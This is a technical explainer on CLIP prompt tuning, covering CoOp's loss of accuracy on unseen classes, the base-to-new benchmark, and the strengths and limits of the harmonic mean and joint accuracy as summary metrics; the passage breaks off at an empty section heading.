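# The base-to-new trade-off in CLIP prompt tuning: why learned prompts lose accuracy on unseen classes

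## CLIP, learned prompts and the test on unseen classes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest match. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a particular dataset by replacing the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors trained on a small set of labelled images. The tuned classifier is usually better on the classes in that labelled set, called the base classes, but often worse on the dataset's other classes, called the new classes, where it is sometimes less accurate than CLIP with no tuning. This pattern is called the base-to-new trade-off, and since 2022 researchers have mostly measured it with one standard test.

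### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover as many visual concepts as they could, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

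The training task is matching. A batch of N images and their N captions allows N × N pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) of the real pairs and lowers it for all the others. For image i, with image feature $f_i$ and caption feature $u_i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(f_i,u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(f_i,u_j)/\tau)}$$

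and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption against the N images. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey of methods for adapting such models, write out both halves; the full loss is their average. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared more than a billion pairings. They had first tried to predict the actual words of each caption, and dropped that because matching reached the same accuracy with much less computation.

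Classification reuses the matching ability without any further training. Take a dataset with K classes. Put each class name into a template, run the K sentences through the text encoder, and keep the K output vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$. These are the text features. The image encoder supplies the image feature $f$, and the probability of class i is a softmax over the cosine similarities:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

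The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities separate. It is learned during pretraining along with CLIP's other parameters, but Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a class whose text feature has a cosine similarity to the image 0.01 higher than a rival's gets about 2.7 times the rival's probability, and a difference of 0.05 makes it almost 150 times. Small changes in a text feature can therefore change which class CLIP predicts.

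A conventional image classifier also has one weight vector per class, but those vectors start as random numbers and are learned from labelled examples, so a class with no examples has no usable weights. In CLIP, the weight vector is the text feature, which the text encoder produces from a sentence. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. For example, encoding "a photo of a wind farm" produces a detector for wind farms. Using CLIP with a hand-written prompt and no training on the target dataset is called zero-shot CLIP.

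The wording of the sentence can affect accuracy by a surprising amount. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, putting "a" before the class name raises accuracy by more than five percentage points. A bare class name is often ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog, but the word alone could also mean the athlete. Captions on the web are also rarely a single word, so a bare class name is unlike most of the pretraining text. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a [class]." was a good default and that a hint such as "a type of pet" helped on specialised datasets.

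### CoOp: replacing the words with trainable vectors

That last example comes from *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Context Optimization (CoOp) to avoid choosing prompt words by trial and error. Nearly all later work on CLIP prompt tuning starts from CoOp.

Before a Transformer processes a sentence, it looks up a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). In CLIP's standard text encoder these vectors have 512 numbers each. CoOp leaves the vectors for the class name alone and replaces the ones for the surrounding words with M trainable vectors, called context vectors. The prompt for class i becomes

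$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i]$$

where $c_i$ stands for the ordinary word vectors of the class name. The same $v_1, \dots, v_M$ appear in the prompt of every class. Writing $g$ for the text encoder, the text feature of class i is now $g(t_i)$, and the prediction rule is the earlier softmax with $g(t_i)$ in place of $w_i$.

During training, the text encoder turns each base class's prompt into a text feature, and the image encoder turns a labelled training image into an image feature. The softmax then gives a probability to each base class. The loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct class $y$, which is small when the correct class has nearly all the probability. Both encoders' weights are frozen, but the text encoder is still differentiable with respect to its input, so the gradient of the loss can be backpropagated through it to the context vectors, which gradient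 descent then adjusts. Every base class's prompt contains the same context vectors, so each update sums contributions from all the base classes. New classes contribute nothing because they are not in the softmax during training.

Passing the gradient through the text encoder seems worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple correction added to the encoder's output, which doesn't use the encoder's internal structure, and it helped less than the context vectors did. Freezing CLIP's weights matters too, since accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28% when they fine-tuned the image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class.

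With M = 4, the setting used in the base-to-new test, prompt tuning trains only 4 × 512 = 2,048 parameters and leaves roughly 150 million frozen. Even so few parameters can overfit, because they sit at the input of a large network and each of them affects the text feature of every class.

The learned vectors do not translate into readable text. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to each vector. A few suited the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for the pet dataset, but they appeared among many fragments that made no sense together. When training started from the word vectors of "a photo of a", the nearest words were mostly the same afterwards. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the nearest words, since they may not share the vectors' meaning.

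Because all classes share the same context and the class name stays as text, a trained prompt also works for classes it was never trained on. For example, appending "wind farm" to the four context vectors and running the encoder produces a classifier weight for that class. CoOp's second version, which trains a separate context for each class, is not relevant here because a class absent from training would have no context vectors.

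### The base-to-new test

In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how well such a prompt works on those other classes. The paper introduced CoCoOp, a method that adjusts the context vectors for each image, and a test that has stayed in use longer than many of the methods compared on it. The test uses the 11 datasets of the CoOp paper. The class and image counts below, and the hand-written prompts for zero-shot CLIP, also come from the CoOp paper.

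| Dataset | Images | Classes | Test images | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | a photo of a [class]. |
| Caltech101 | Everyday objects | 100 | 2,465 | a photo of a [class]. |
| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 | a photo of a [class], a type of pet. |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 196 | 8,041 | a photo of a [class]. |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 102 | 2,463 | a photo of a [class], a type of flower. |
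| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 30,300 | a photo of [class], a type of food. |
| FGVCAircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | 3,333 | a photo of a [class], a type of aircraft. |
| SUN397 | Scenes, indoor and outdoor | 397 | 19,850 | a photo of a [class]. |
| DTD | Textures, such as "bubbly" or "dotted" | 47 | 1,692 | [class] texture. |
| EuroSAT | Land seen from satellites | 10 | 8,100 | a centered satellite photo of [class]. |
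| UCF101 | Human actions, one frame from each video | 101 | 3,783 | a photo of a person doing [class]. |

The benchmark splits each dataset's classes into two halves, base and new. The usual code sorts the labels and cuts the list in the middle, giving the extra class to the base half when the number is odd, so OxfordPets has 19 base breeds and 18 new ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that this procedure does not ensure the halves are equally hard. A gap between base and new accuracy is therefore weak evidence that prompt tuning has reduced accuracy on the new classes. Comparing learned prompts with zero-shot CLIP on the same half is more informative.

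Tuning uses 16 labelled images, or shots, for each base class, which comes to 80 images for EuroSAT and 8,000 for ImageNet. The image encoder is ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer that processes a picture as a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches. The four context vectors start as the word vectors of "a photo of a". The reported accuracy is the average of three runs on the original test images.

At test time, the model chooses only among base class names for an image of a base class, and only among new class names for an image of a new class. On EuroSAT, every test image is therefore a five-way choice. This is easier than the task in actual use, where nobody knows beforehand which half of the classes an image belongs to. It also hides any tendency of a tuned model to give base class names to images of new classes, because those names aren't among the options. The CoCoOp paper also includes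 a test in which the model chooses among all the classes at once, but testing the two halves separately became the standard.

This protocol is still in use. *PERL* (2026) uses the same 11 datasets, the even split, ViT-B/16 and 16 shots. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) also reports on 11 datasets. But training schedules vary between papers (*PERL* trains every method for a single pass over the data), so the same method may score differently from one paper to another even when the stated protocol is the same.

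### What "new" means

Papers call the second half of the classes "new", "novel" or "unseen" because they are not used in tuning. Marouf and colleagues, for example, describe novel classes as "absent from the fine-tuning data". But CLIP's pretraining data may well contain thousands of pictures of these classes with suitable captions. "Zero-shot" is also used more loosely here than it once was in computer vision, where it usually meant recognising categories with no training examples. Radford and colleagues state that they use the term for unseen datasets.

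Most of the new classes were probably in the pretraining data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in large public collections of image-text pairs. The concepts came from a set of evaluation datasets that includes all 11 above. The zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on those collections rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's count. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million pretraining samples most similar to the test sets. OpenAI never released its own 400 million pairs, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count for the original CLIP. But concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the public collections, and those in OpenAI's data are probably similar.

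Seeing a concept in pretraining is different from seeing the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining data for duplicates of test images from 35 datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so leaked test images seem to be a minor problem.

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tested how much tuned models depend on this earlier exposure. They made CLIP forget one dataset at a time by shrinking the weights that mattered much for that dataset but little for others, then tuned the resulting model on a few images of the forgotten classes. Averaged over seven datasets and 1 to 16 shots, CoOp's accuracy was 15.3%, compared with 71.4% when CLIP was intact. Accuracy on unrelated datasets barely moved, and small CLIP models trained from scratch without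 any dogs, birds or vehicles gave similar few-shot results to models that had forgotten them, which suggests that the procedure had not simply broken the model. The experiment has no untrained classes, so it does not measure the base-to-new loss, but it does suggest that a learned prompt mostly draws on what the encoders already learned in pretraining.

So the base-to-new test measures how well tuning preserves CLIP's existing ability to recognize the new classes, more than whether tuning improves it. When new-class accuracy falls below that of zero-shot CLIP, tuning has damaged that ability.

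According to the CoCoOp paper, the hand-written prompts used as the baseline were "intensively tuned" using all the classes in the test data, including the new ones. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing CLIP. The baseline therefore has some advantage on the new classes over a prompt trained only on base classes. The size of this advantage is hard to estimate. It is probably small on Flowers102, where anyone who knew the dataset's name might have thought of adding "a type of flower", but it could be larger where the phrasing is less obvious, as with EuroSAT's "centered satellite photo".

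The learned prompt also does not always start from the hand-written wording. CoOp's vectors begin as "a photo of a" on every dataset, which matches the hand-written prompt on ImageNet, Caltech101, StanfordCars and SUN397. On the other seven datasets, the hand-written prompt has extra or different words that the learned prompt starts without.

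## The size of the loss and the harmonic mean used to summarise it

Most papers that quantify the base-to-new loss use the averages that Zhou and colleagues published with CoCoOp in 2022. Across the 11 datasets, zero-shot CLIP averaged 69.34% accuracy on the base classes and 74.22% on the new classes, while CoOp's learned prompts averaged 82.69% and 63.22%. Tuning raised accuracy by 13.35 percentage points on the base classes, which were used for training, and lowered it by 11.00 points on the new classes.

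Researchers still compare against these figures. For example, *MMLoP* (2026), which introduces a low-rank form of prompt tuning, lists the same CLIP and CoOp averages in its results table. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain a loss of this size. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization* (Zang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) gives a spread of ±0.51 for CoOp's average new-class accuracy, about a twentieth of the loss.

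The CoCoOp paper describes CoOp's problem as a gap of almost 20 points between base and new accuracy. That overstates the loss, because most of the gap comes from the improvement on the base classes. The two halves also differ in difficulty. Without tuning, CLIP is 4.88 points more accurate on the new half, and it does better there on nine of the 11 datasets (all except ImageNet and Caltech101). CoOp's gap of 19.47 points is its gain of 13.35 on the base classes plus its loss of 11.00 on the new classes, minus CLIP's original 4.88-point advantage on the new half.

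### The loss on each dataset

The table gives the 2022 accuracies in percent, with the largest new-class loss at the top.

| Dataset | CLIP base | CoOp base | Change | CLIP new | CoOp new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 70.53 | 84.69 | +14.16 | 77.50 | 56.05 | −21.45 |
| DTD | 53.24 | 79.44 | +26.20 | 59.90 | 41.18 | −18.72 |
| Flowers102 | 72.08 | 97.60 | +25.52 | 77.80 | 59.67 | −18.13 |
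| StanfordCars | 63.37 | 78.12 | +14.75 | 74.89 | 60.40 | −14.49 |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.19 | 40.44 | +13.25 | 36.29 | 22.30 | −13.99 |
| SUN397 | 69.36 | 80.60 | +11.24 | 75.35 | 65.89 | −9.46 |
| EuroSAT | 56.48 | 92.19 | +35.71 | 64.05 | 54.74 | −9.31 |
| Food101 | 90.10 | 88.33 | −1.77 | 91.22 | 82.26 | −8.96 |
| Caltech101 | 96.84 | 98.00 | +1.16 | 94.00 | 89.81 | −4.19 |
| OxfordPets | 91.17 | 93.67 | +2.50 | 97.26 | 95.29 | −1.97 |
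| ImageNet | 72.43 | 76.47 | +4.04 | 68.14 | 67.88 | −0.26 |
| Average | 69.34 | 82.69 | +13.35 | 74.22 | 63.22 | −11.00 |

New-class accuracy fell on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On UCF101, the new-class error rate almost doubled, from 22.5% to 44.0%. On FGVCAircraft, where CLIP's accuracy is already low, CoOp scored 14 points lower than CLIP, a relative drop of nearly two fifths. On ImageNet, accuracy barely fell.

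A larger gain on the base classes does not reliably mean a larger loss on the new ones. EuroSAT had by far the largest gain but only a middling loss, while UCF101 gained less than half as much and lost more than twice as much. On Food101, accuracy fell on both the base and new classes. CLIP already classified 90% of the base dishes correctly, and training the prompt on 16 photographs of each dish slightly lowered accuracy on other photographs of the same dishes.

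On some datasets, part of the loss may come from CoOp's starting point. The three largest losses are on UCF101, DTD and Flowers102, where the hand-written prompt has helpful wording that CoOp's initial vectors lack. On StanfordCars and SUN397, however, CoOp starts from exactly the words of the hand-written prompt, so training itself must have lowered new-class accuracy by 14.49 and 9.46 points.

CoOp also loses accuracy on new classes when CLIP's image encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*, which introduces the tuning method ProLIP, includes results for this encoder with four shots per class. CoOp's average base accuracy was 71.96%, up from CLIP's 61.72%, and its new accuracy was 61.26%, down from 65.91%. New-class accuracy fell on 10 of the 11 datasets, with DTD and UCF101 again losing the most, and rose by 0.18 points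 on OxfordPets. The average loss of 4.65 points is less than half the loss with ViT-B/16, but the encoder and the number of shots both changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

### The harmonic mean

To rank methods by a single number, papers combine the two accuracies into their harmonic mean. With b for base accuracy and n for new accuracy,

$$H = \frac{2bn}{b+n}$$

The harmonic mean of base and new accuracy is 2 × 69.34 × 74.22 / (69.34 + 74.22) = 71.70 for CLIP and 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66 for CoOp. The arithmetic mean would put CoOp ahead, at 72.96 against 71.78.

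Writing m for the arithmetic mean and d for the difference between the two accuracies makes the reason visible:

$$H = m - \frac{d^2}{4m}$$

The harmonic mean H is the arithmetic mean minus a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between base and new accuracy. CLIP's accuracies differ by 4.88 points, so its penalty is 0.08 points. CoOp's differ by 19.47 points, so its penalty is 1.30 points, slightly more than its lead over CLIP in the arithmetic mean.

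The measure comes from generalised zero-shot learning, an older task in which a classifier trains on images of some classes (the seen classes) and must also recognise unseen classes from descriptions such as lists of attributes. Xian and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested 11 models and found that many of them hardly ever recognised an unseen class. On aPY, a dataset of 32 object classes, a model called ConSE labelled 91.2% of the seen-class images correctly and 0.0% of the unseen-class images. Its arithmetic mean is 45.6, the highest of the 11, but its harmonic mean is zero. A version of CMT had the highest harmonic mean, 19.0, with 74.2% on seen classes and 10.9% on unseen ones. Xian and colleagues wanted high accuracy on both kinds of class, and they chose the harmonic mean because a very high score on the seen classes can't make up for failure on the unseen ones.

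For models like ConSE this is clearly the right choice. CLIP prompt tuning is a milder case, as even CoOp still classifies most new-class images correctly on average, and there the details of the formula start to matter. One of them is the rate at which H exchanges one accuracy for the other. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial b} = \frac{2n^2}{(b+n)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial n} = \frac{2b^2}{(b+n)^2}$$

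The derivative of H with respect to new accuracy n, divided by its derivative with respect to base accuracy b, is (b/n)². This is the number of points of base accuracy needed to change H as much as one point of new accuracy. For CoOp it is (82.69/63.22)², or about 1.7. Another point of new accuracy would add 0.64 to H, and another point of base accuracy would add 0.38. For CLIP the ratio is 0.87, so a point of new accuracy raises H slightly less than a point of base accuracy does. On DTD, where the ratio between CoOp's two accuracies is largest, it is 3.7.

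These rates hold for small changes. For a large move from (b₁, n₁) to (b₂, n₂), H stays the same if the model gains b₁b₂/(n₁n₂) points of base accuracy for each point of new accuracy it loses. Between CLIP and CoOp, this break-even rate is 1.222. CoOp gained 13.35 points of base accuracy and lost 11.00 points of new accuracy, a rate of 1.214, so its H is slightly lower than CLIP's.

The rate at which base accuracy trades against new accuracy in H follows from the formula alone, not from how people use these models. Someone who expects nearly all images to show base classes should give base accuracy more weight than it has in H, and someone who mostly needs the new classes should give it less. The rate also depends on how difficult the two halves are. On FGVCAircraft, zero-shot CLIP scores 27.19% on the base half and 36.29% on the new half. Gaining one point on the base half and losing one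 on the new half would raise H from 31.09 to 31.34, only because an alphabetical split put the easier aircraft in the new half.

Very different models can also have the same H. A classifier with perfect base accuracy would match CLIP's H of 71.70 with a new-class accuracy of 55.9%, 18 points below CLIP's. H alone doesn't show whether a method has kept CLIP's ability on the new classes or offset a loss there with gains on the base classes. Papers normally report the two accuracies as well. *PPOM* (2026), for example, which describes an add-on for models that are already tuned, reports base accuracy, new accuracy and H.

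### Two ways of averaging over the datasets

A benchmark with 11 datasets needs one more step, and papers do it in two ways. Some average the base accuracies and the new accuracies over the datasets and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The CoCoOp paper does this, as does MaPLe, a later method that tunes prompts in both encoders. Others compute H for each dataset and average the 11 values, as ProGrad, another prompt-tuning method, does. *CLIP’s Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* sets out both formulas and recomputes several methods each way:

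| Method (ViT-B/16) | H of the average accuracies | Average of the 11 H values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.70 | 71.59 |
| CoOp | 71.66 | 70.83 |
| CoCoOp | 75.83 | 75.44 |
| MaPLe | 78.55 | 78.27 |
| ProLIP | 79.06 | 78.85 |

Averaging the accuracies across datasets before computing H puts CoOp 0.04 below CLIP, while computing H for each dataset and averaging the results puts it about 0.75 below. The second method never gives a higher score than the first, because H is a concave function of the two accuracies, and the methods agree only if the ratio of base to new accuracy is the same on every dataset. CLIP's ratio varies fairly little, from 0.75 on FGVCAircraft to 1.06 on ImageNet, and its two scores differ by 0.11. CoOp's ratio ranges from 0.98 on OxfordPets to 1.93 on DTD. Averaging the accuracies first lets datasets with a high ratio offset datasets with a low one, which hides some of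 the imbalance and raises CoOp's score by 0.83.

That is more than the difference between some competing methods. ProLIP leads MaPLe by 0.51 or 0.58 points, depending on the convention. If the two scores were copied from papers using different conventions, the lead could appear to be 0.30 or 0.79 points.

The individual values show how much a single dataset can matter:

| Dataset | CLIP H | CoOp H | Difference |
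|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 60.03 | 68.69 | +8.66 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 71.92 | +1.70 |
| OxfordPets | 94.12 | 94.47 | +0.35 |
| SUN397 | 72.23 | 72.51 | +0.28 |
| StanfordCars | 68.65 | 68.13 | −0.52 |
| Flowers102 | 74.83 | 74.06 | −0.77 |
| Caltech101 | 95.40 | 93.73 | −1.67 |
| DTD | 56.37 | 54.24 | −2.13 |
| FGVCAircraft | 31.09 | 28.75 | −2.34 |
| UCF101 | 73.85 | 67.46 | −6.39 |
| Food101 | 90.66 | 85.19 | −5.47 |

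CoOp has a lower H than CLIP on seven datasets and a higher H on four, and EuroSAT accounts for most of the total gain. Without EuroSAT, CoOp would be 1.03 points behind CLIP by the CoCoOp paper's convention and 1.70 behind by ProGrad's. The average gives EuroSAT, which has ten classes, the same weight as ImageNet, which has a thousand. H on EuroSAT is also unstable, with a spread of ±4.35 across another group's five CoOp runs, compared with ±0.49 on StanfordCars.

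Zang and colleagues give a spread of ±0.54 for the average H of 71.66. CoOp and CLIP are roughly level on this measure, because the difference of 0.04 between them is far too small to rank them, and even 0.75 is not much larger than the spread.

### Choosing among all the classes at once

Xian and colleagues computed H from a harder test than the one now standard for CLIP. Their models had to choose among seen and unseen classes together. The CLIP benchmark uses the same formula but tests seen and unseen classes separately.

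*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested several zero-shot methods with separate and joint label sets. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, one version of the SynC method scored 67.3% on seen classes and 70.1% on unseen ones when it chose only among the classes in the correct group, for a harmonic mean of 68.7. When it chose among all 50, it still scored 67.3% on seen classes but only 0.3% on unseen ones, because it labelled nearly every unseen animal as a seen one. The harmonic mean fell to 0.6. The researchers attribute this to training, in which the classifiers for seen classes were never given unseen classes as counterexamples and so produced scores that were too high.

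A learned prompt for CLIP doesn't fail this badly, since the same text encoder and context vectors produce the text features for both halves of the classes. In the CoCoOp paper's joint test, average accuracy was 65.22% for CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp. CoOp and CLIP are again nearly level, and CoCoOp's lead over CLIP is 3.91 points, close to its lead of 4.13 in H.

An image counts as correct in the joint test only if the right class outscores every other class in both halves, so joint accuracy can't be higher than separate accuracy. The difference is the share of images for which the right class scores highest in its own half but lower than a class from the other half. If the two halves have about the same number of test images, this share is about 6.6% for CLIP, 7.4% for CoOp and 7.0% for CoCoOp. Confusion between the halves therefore causes errors in all three models, and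 slightly more after tuning.

*DECOOP* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind CoOp and CoCoOp, reports direct measurements of this confusion. On StanfordCars, CLIP gave a base-class name to 8% of the new-class images, and CoOp to 13%. The paper also reports how well each model's highest base-class probability separates base images from new ones, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen base image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing gives 50%. The average over the 11 datasets was 80.67% for CLIP, 75.81% for CoOp and 78.72% for CoCoOp. CoCoOp therefore separates base images from new ones less well than CLIP does, even though it clearly beats CLIP on H and on joint accuracy.

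The DeCoOp group's main objection to H is that it can move in the opposite direction from joint accuracy. The table lists the cases where this happens when CLIP is compared with CoOp or with SHIP, a method that trains a generator to produce artificial image features from class names. The accuracies come from the group's own runs and differ somewhat from the 2022 figures.

| Method and test | H, CLIP → tuned | Joint accuracy, CLIP → tuned |
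|---|---|---|
| SHIP, StanfordCars | 68.75 → 69.71 | 65.39 → 64.67 |
| SHIP, OxfordPets | 92.93 → 94.44 | 88.03 → 86.78 |
| SHIP, SUN397 | 72.26 → 72.57 | 62.57 → 60.42 |
| SHIP, average with the ViT-B/32 encoder | 67.13 → 69.25 | 60.36 → 59.91 |
| SHIP, FGVCAircraft | 30.25 → 27.13 | 23.94 → 24.44 |
| SHIP, DTD | 57.32 → 56.82 | 44.56 → 47.58 |
| CoOp, FGVCAircraft | 30.25 → 29.38 | 23.94 → 24.80 |
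| CoOp, DTD | 57.32 → 57.22 | 44.56 → 48.18 |

(All rows but the fourth use ViT-B/16.)

Several of these changes are smaller than the spread between runs. CoOp's H on DTD, for example, varied by ±2.37, so a fall of 0.10 is effectively no change. The table better supports the claim that H can stay about the same while joint accuracy moves by two to four points, as with SHIP on SUN397 and CoOp on DTD. The two measures mostly agree across the six methods compared. Ranking by joint accuracy instead of H moves SHIP from third to fifth and leaves the others in the same order.

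H and joint accuracy can also disagree for reasons other than confusion between the halves. Joint accuracy counts every image equally, whereas H penalises imbalance between the two accuracies. On DTD, the 2022 figures show CoOp's H falling by 2.13 points while the arithmetic mean of the same two accuracies rises by 3.74, about as much as joint accuracy rose in the DeCoOp group's runs. This difference in averaging could therefore explain the DTD case by itself. SHIP's results need another explanation. On StanfordCars, OxfordPets and SUN397, its AUROC was slightly higher than CLIP's, yet its joint accuracy was lower. SHIP may separate the two kinds of image as well as CLIP does but score one half too high overall, which a constant correction could partly fix.

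*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any model there is another with the same H that is worse at telling base images from new ones. For example, adding a large constant to the score of every base class doesn't change the ranking among the base classes or among the new classes, so the two separate accuracies and H stay the same. But when the model has to choose among all the classes together, it now gives every new-class image a base-class name.

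Testing base and new classes separately also allows a trivial solution: use CoOp's learned prompt when the list contains base classes and the hand-written prompt when it contains new ones. With the 2022 averages, this system would score 82.69% on base classes and 74.22% on new ones, for an H of 78.23. That is 2.40 points above CoCoOp and only 0.32 below MaPLe, with no training beyond CoOp's. In actual use, the system would have to choose a prompt for each image, and DeCoOp trains detectors to do this.

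Hua and colleagues point out that joint accuracy has a weakness too, because it depends on the proportion of test images that come from new classes. In the DeCoOp group's joint test, CoOp was 1.65 points more accurate than CLIP overall (65.57% against 63.92%) but 7.76 points less accurate on the new-class images (57.73% against 65.49%). If half of the test images were new, CoOp must have been about 11 points better on the base images, and CLIP would overtake it once new classes made up more than about 59% of the images. A ranking by joint accuracy therefore holds only for the mix of images in the test set, and the mix in practice is usually not known in advance.

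Hua and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the mix of base and new images. It is the probability that, for one base image and one new image drawn at random, the model classifies each correctly within its own half of the classes and its detector gives the base image the higher "base" score. With a perfect detector, this equals the product of the base and new accuracies, and any confusion between the halves lowers it.

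### Plotting the whole curve

All of these comparisons except the last place each model at a single point, although most models can trade one accuracy for the other after training. Chao and colleagues did this by subtracting a constant γ from the scores of all seen classes before the model picked the highest-scoring class. A large positive γ makes the model choose only unseen classes, and a large negative γ makes it choose only seen ones. They plotted the two joint accuracies as a curve over all values of γ and compared methods by the area under it. They mention a single balanced score only in a footnote, as a way to choose one γ.

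*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) uses the same curve and criticises H because it describes a model at only one degree of bias towards seen or unseen classes, and this bias differs between methods. One method may therefore have a higher H than another only because its scores are better balanced between seen and unseen classes, when subtracting a constant from the other method's seen-class scores would have closed the gap.

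In the CLIP benchmark, γ has no effect because the model never compares a base class with a new one. But moving gradually from the hand-written prompt to the learned one also produces a curve, with CLIP at one end and CoOp at the other, and points between them can be better than either. DeCoOp tested one such mixture of the original and tuned prompts in the joint test. Its accuracy was 69.26%, compared with 63.92% for CLIP and 65.58% for CoOp, and its accuracy on the new classes was 65.34%, almost the same as CLIP's 65.48%. The learned prompt evidently contains an improvement that does not require the loss on new classes, but CoOp's results alone don't show this.

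A method can raise H in two ways. It can move along the existing curve to a more balanced point, giving up some base accuracy for enough new accuracy to raise H, or it can reach a better curve, with higher new accuracy at the same base accuracy. H alone cannot separate these cases, because both can produce the same increase. Marouf and colleagues use curves of this kind to distinguish them. They mix the text features of two prompts in varying proportions and check whether the resulting curve passes beyond the point for a single-prompt model.

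Curves have practical drawbacks. The area under a curve includes extreme settings that nobody would use. A working classifier also still needs one setting, which its developers should choose without looking at the new-class test images. Marouf and colleagues choose their setting using two development datasets. Most published results are single points, so readers usually can't compare older methods by their curves.

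A single point per model is still enough to compare two models when one is better on both base and new classes, because the weighting then doesn't matter. On Food101, CLIP is more accurate than CoOp on both. On the other ten datasets, CoOp is better on the base classes and worse on the new ones, so the choice depends on how much each set of classes matters to the user.

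## How a prompt trained on some classes changes the text features of others

CoOp lost accuracy on the new classes of all 11 datasets, although its training uses none of their images or names. The image encoder is frozen, so a photo of a new class has the same image feature as before tuning. Tuning can change only the text features, through the context vectors that all the prompts share.

### What the loss constrains

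The loss depends only on how base classes score relative to one another. EuroSAT has five base and five new classes, which make 45 pairs. The loss covers the 10 pairs of base classes, but not the 10 pairs of new classes, which determine new-class accuracy, or the 25 mixed pairs. On larger datasets, it covers about a quarter of all pairs.

Not every change to the text features matters. Suppose tuning only added the same vector $c$ to all of them. The score of class i for an image feature $f$ would go from $f \cdot w_i$ to $f \cdot w_i + f \cdot c$, and the softmax would become

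$$\frac{\exp((f\cdot w_i + f\cdot c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((f\cdot w_j + f\cdot c)/\tau)} = \frac{\exp(f\cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(f\cdot w_j/\tau)}$$

because the factor $\exp(f\cdot c/\tau)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. No probability would change, on either half. CLIP complicates this a little by dividing each text feature by its length. If adding $c$ left all the features equally long, every score difference would shrink or grow by the same factor, so the model's confidence would change but not its choice of class. The ranking can change only to the extent that the lengths differ.

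The context must therefore work mainly by changing different classes' features in different ways. The text encoder makes this easy because CLIP takes the text feature from the end-of-text token, after the attention layers have mixed the context with the class name. Hand-written prompts rely on the same mixing. Adding "a type of pet" moves the feature for "boxer" away from the athlete and towards the dog, and presumably changes the feature for "beagle" much less.

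The gradient shows the same thing. Write $z_i$ for the text feature of class i scaled to length one, and $J_i$ for the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the context vectors. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, give the general form of the gradient for a prompt shared across classes, a sum over classes of $J_i^\top \nabla_{z_i}\mathcal{L}$. For a single training image, cross-entropy turns this into

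$$\nabla_v \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i \in \text{base}} (p_i - y_i)\, J_i^\top f$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The terms $p_i - y_i$ add up to zero. If the context moved every base class's feature identically, all the $J_i$ would be equal and the gradient would vanish. So training gets its whole signal from the ways in which the context affects the base classes differently.

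A gradient step with learning rate η then moves the text feature of a new class k by approximately

$$\delta z_k \approx \frac{\eta}{\tau}\sum_{i \in \text{base}} (y_i - p_i)\, J_k J_i^\top f$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the base classes except $J_k$, which describes how the frozen encoder responds when class k's name follows the altered context. The step may help class k if the encoder treats it much as it treats the base classes. The step may also hurt class k, and the loss would not reflect this.

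### A two-channel example

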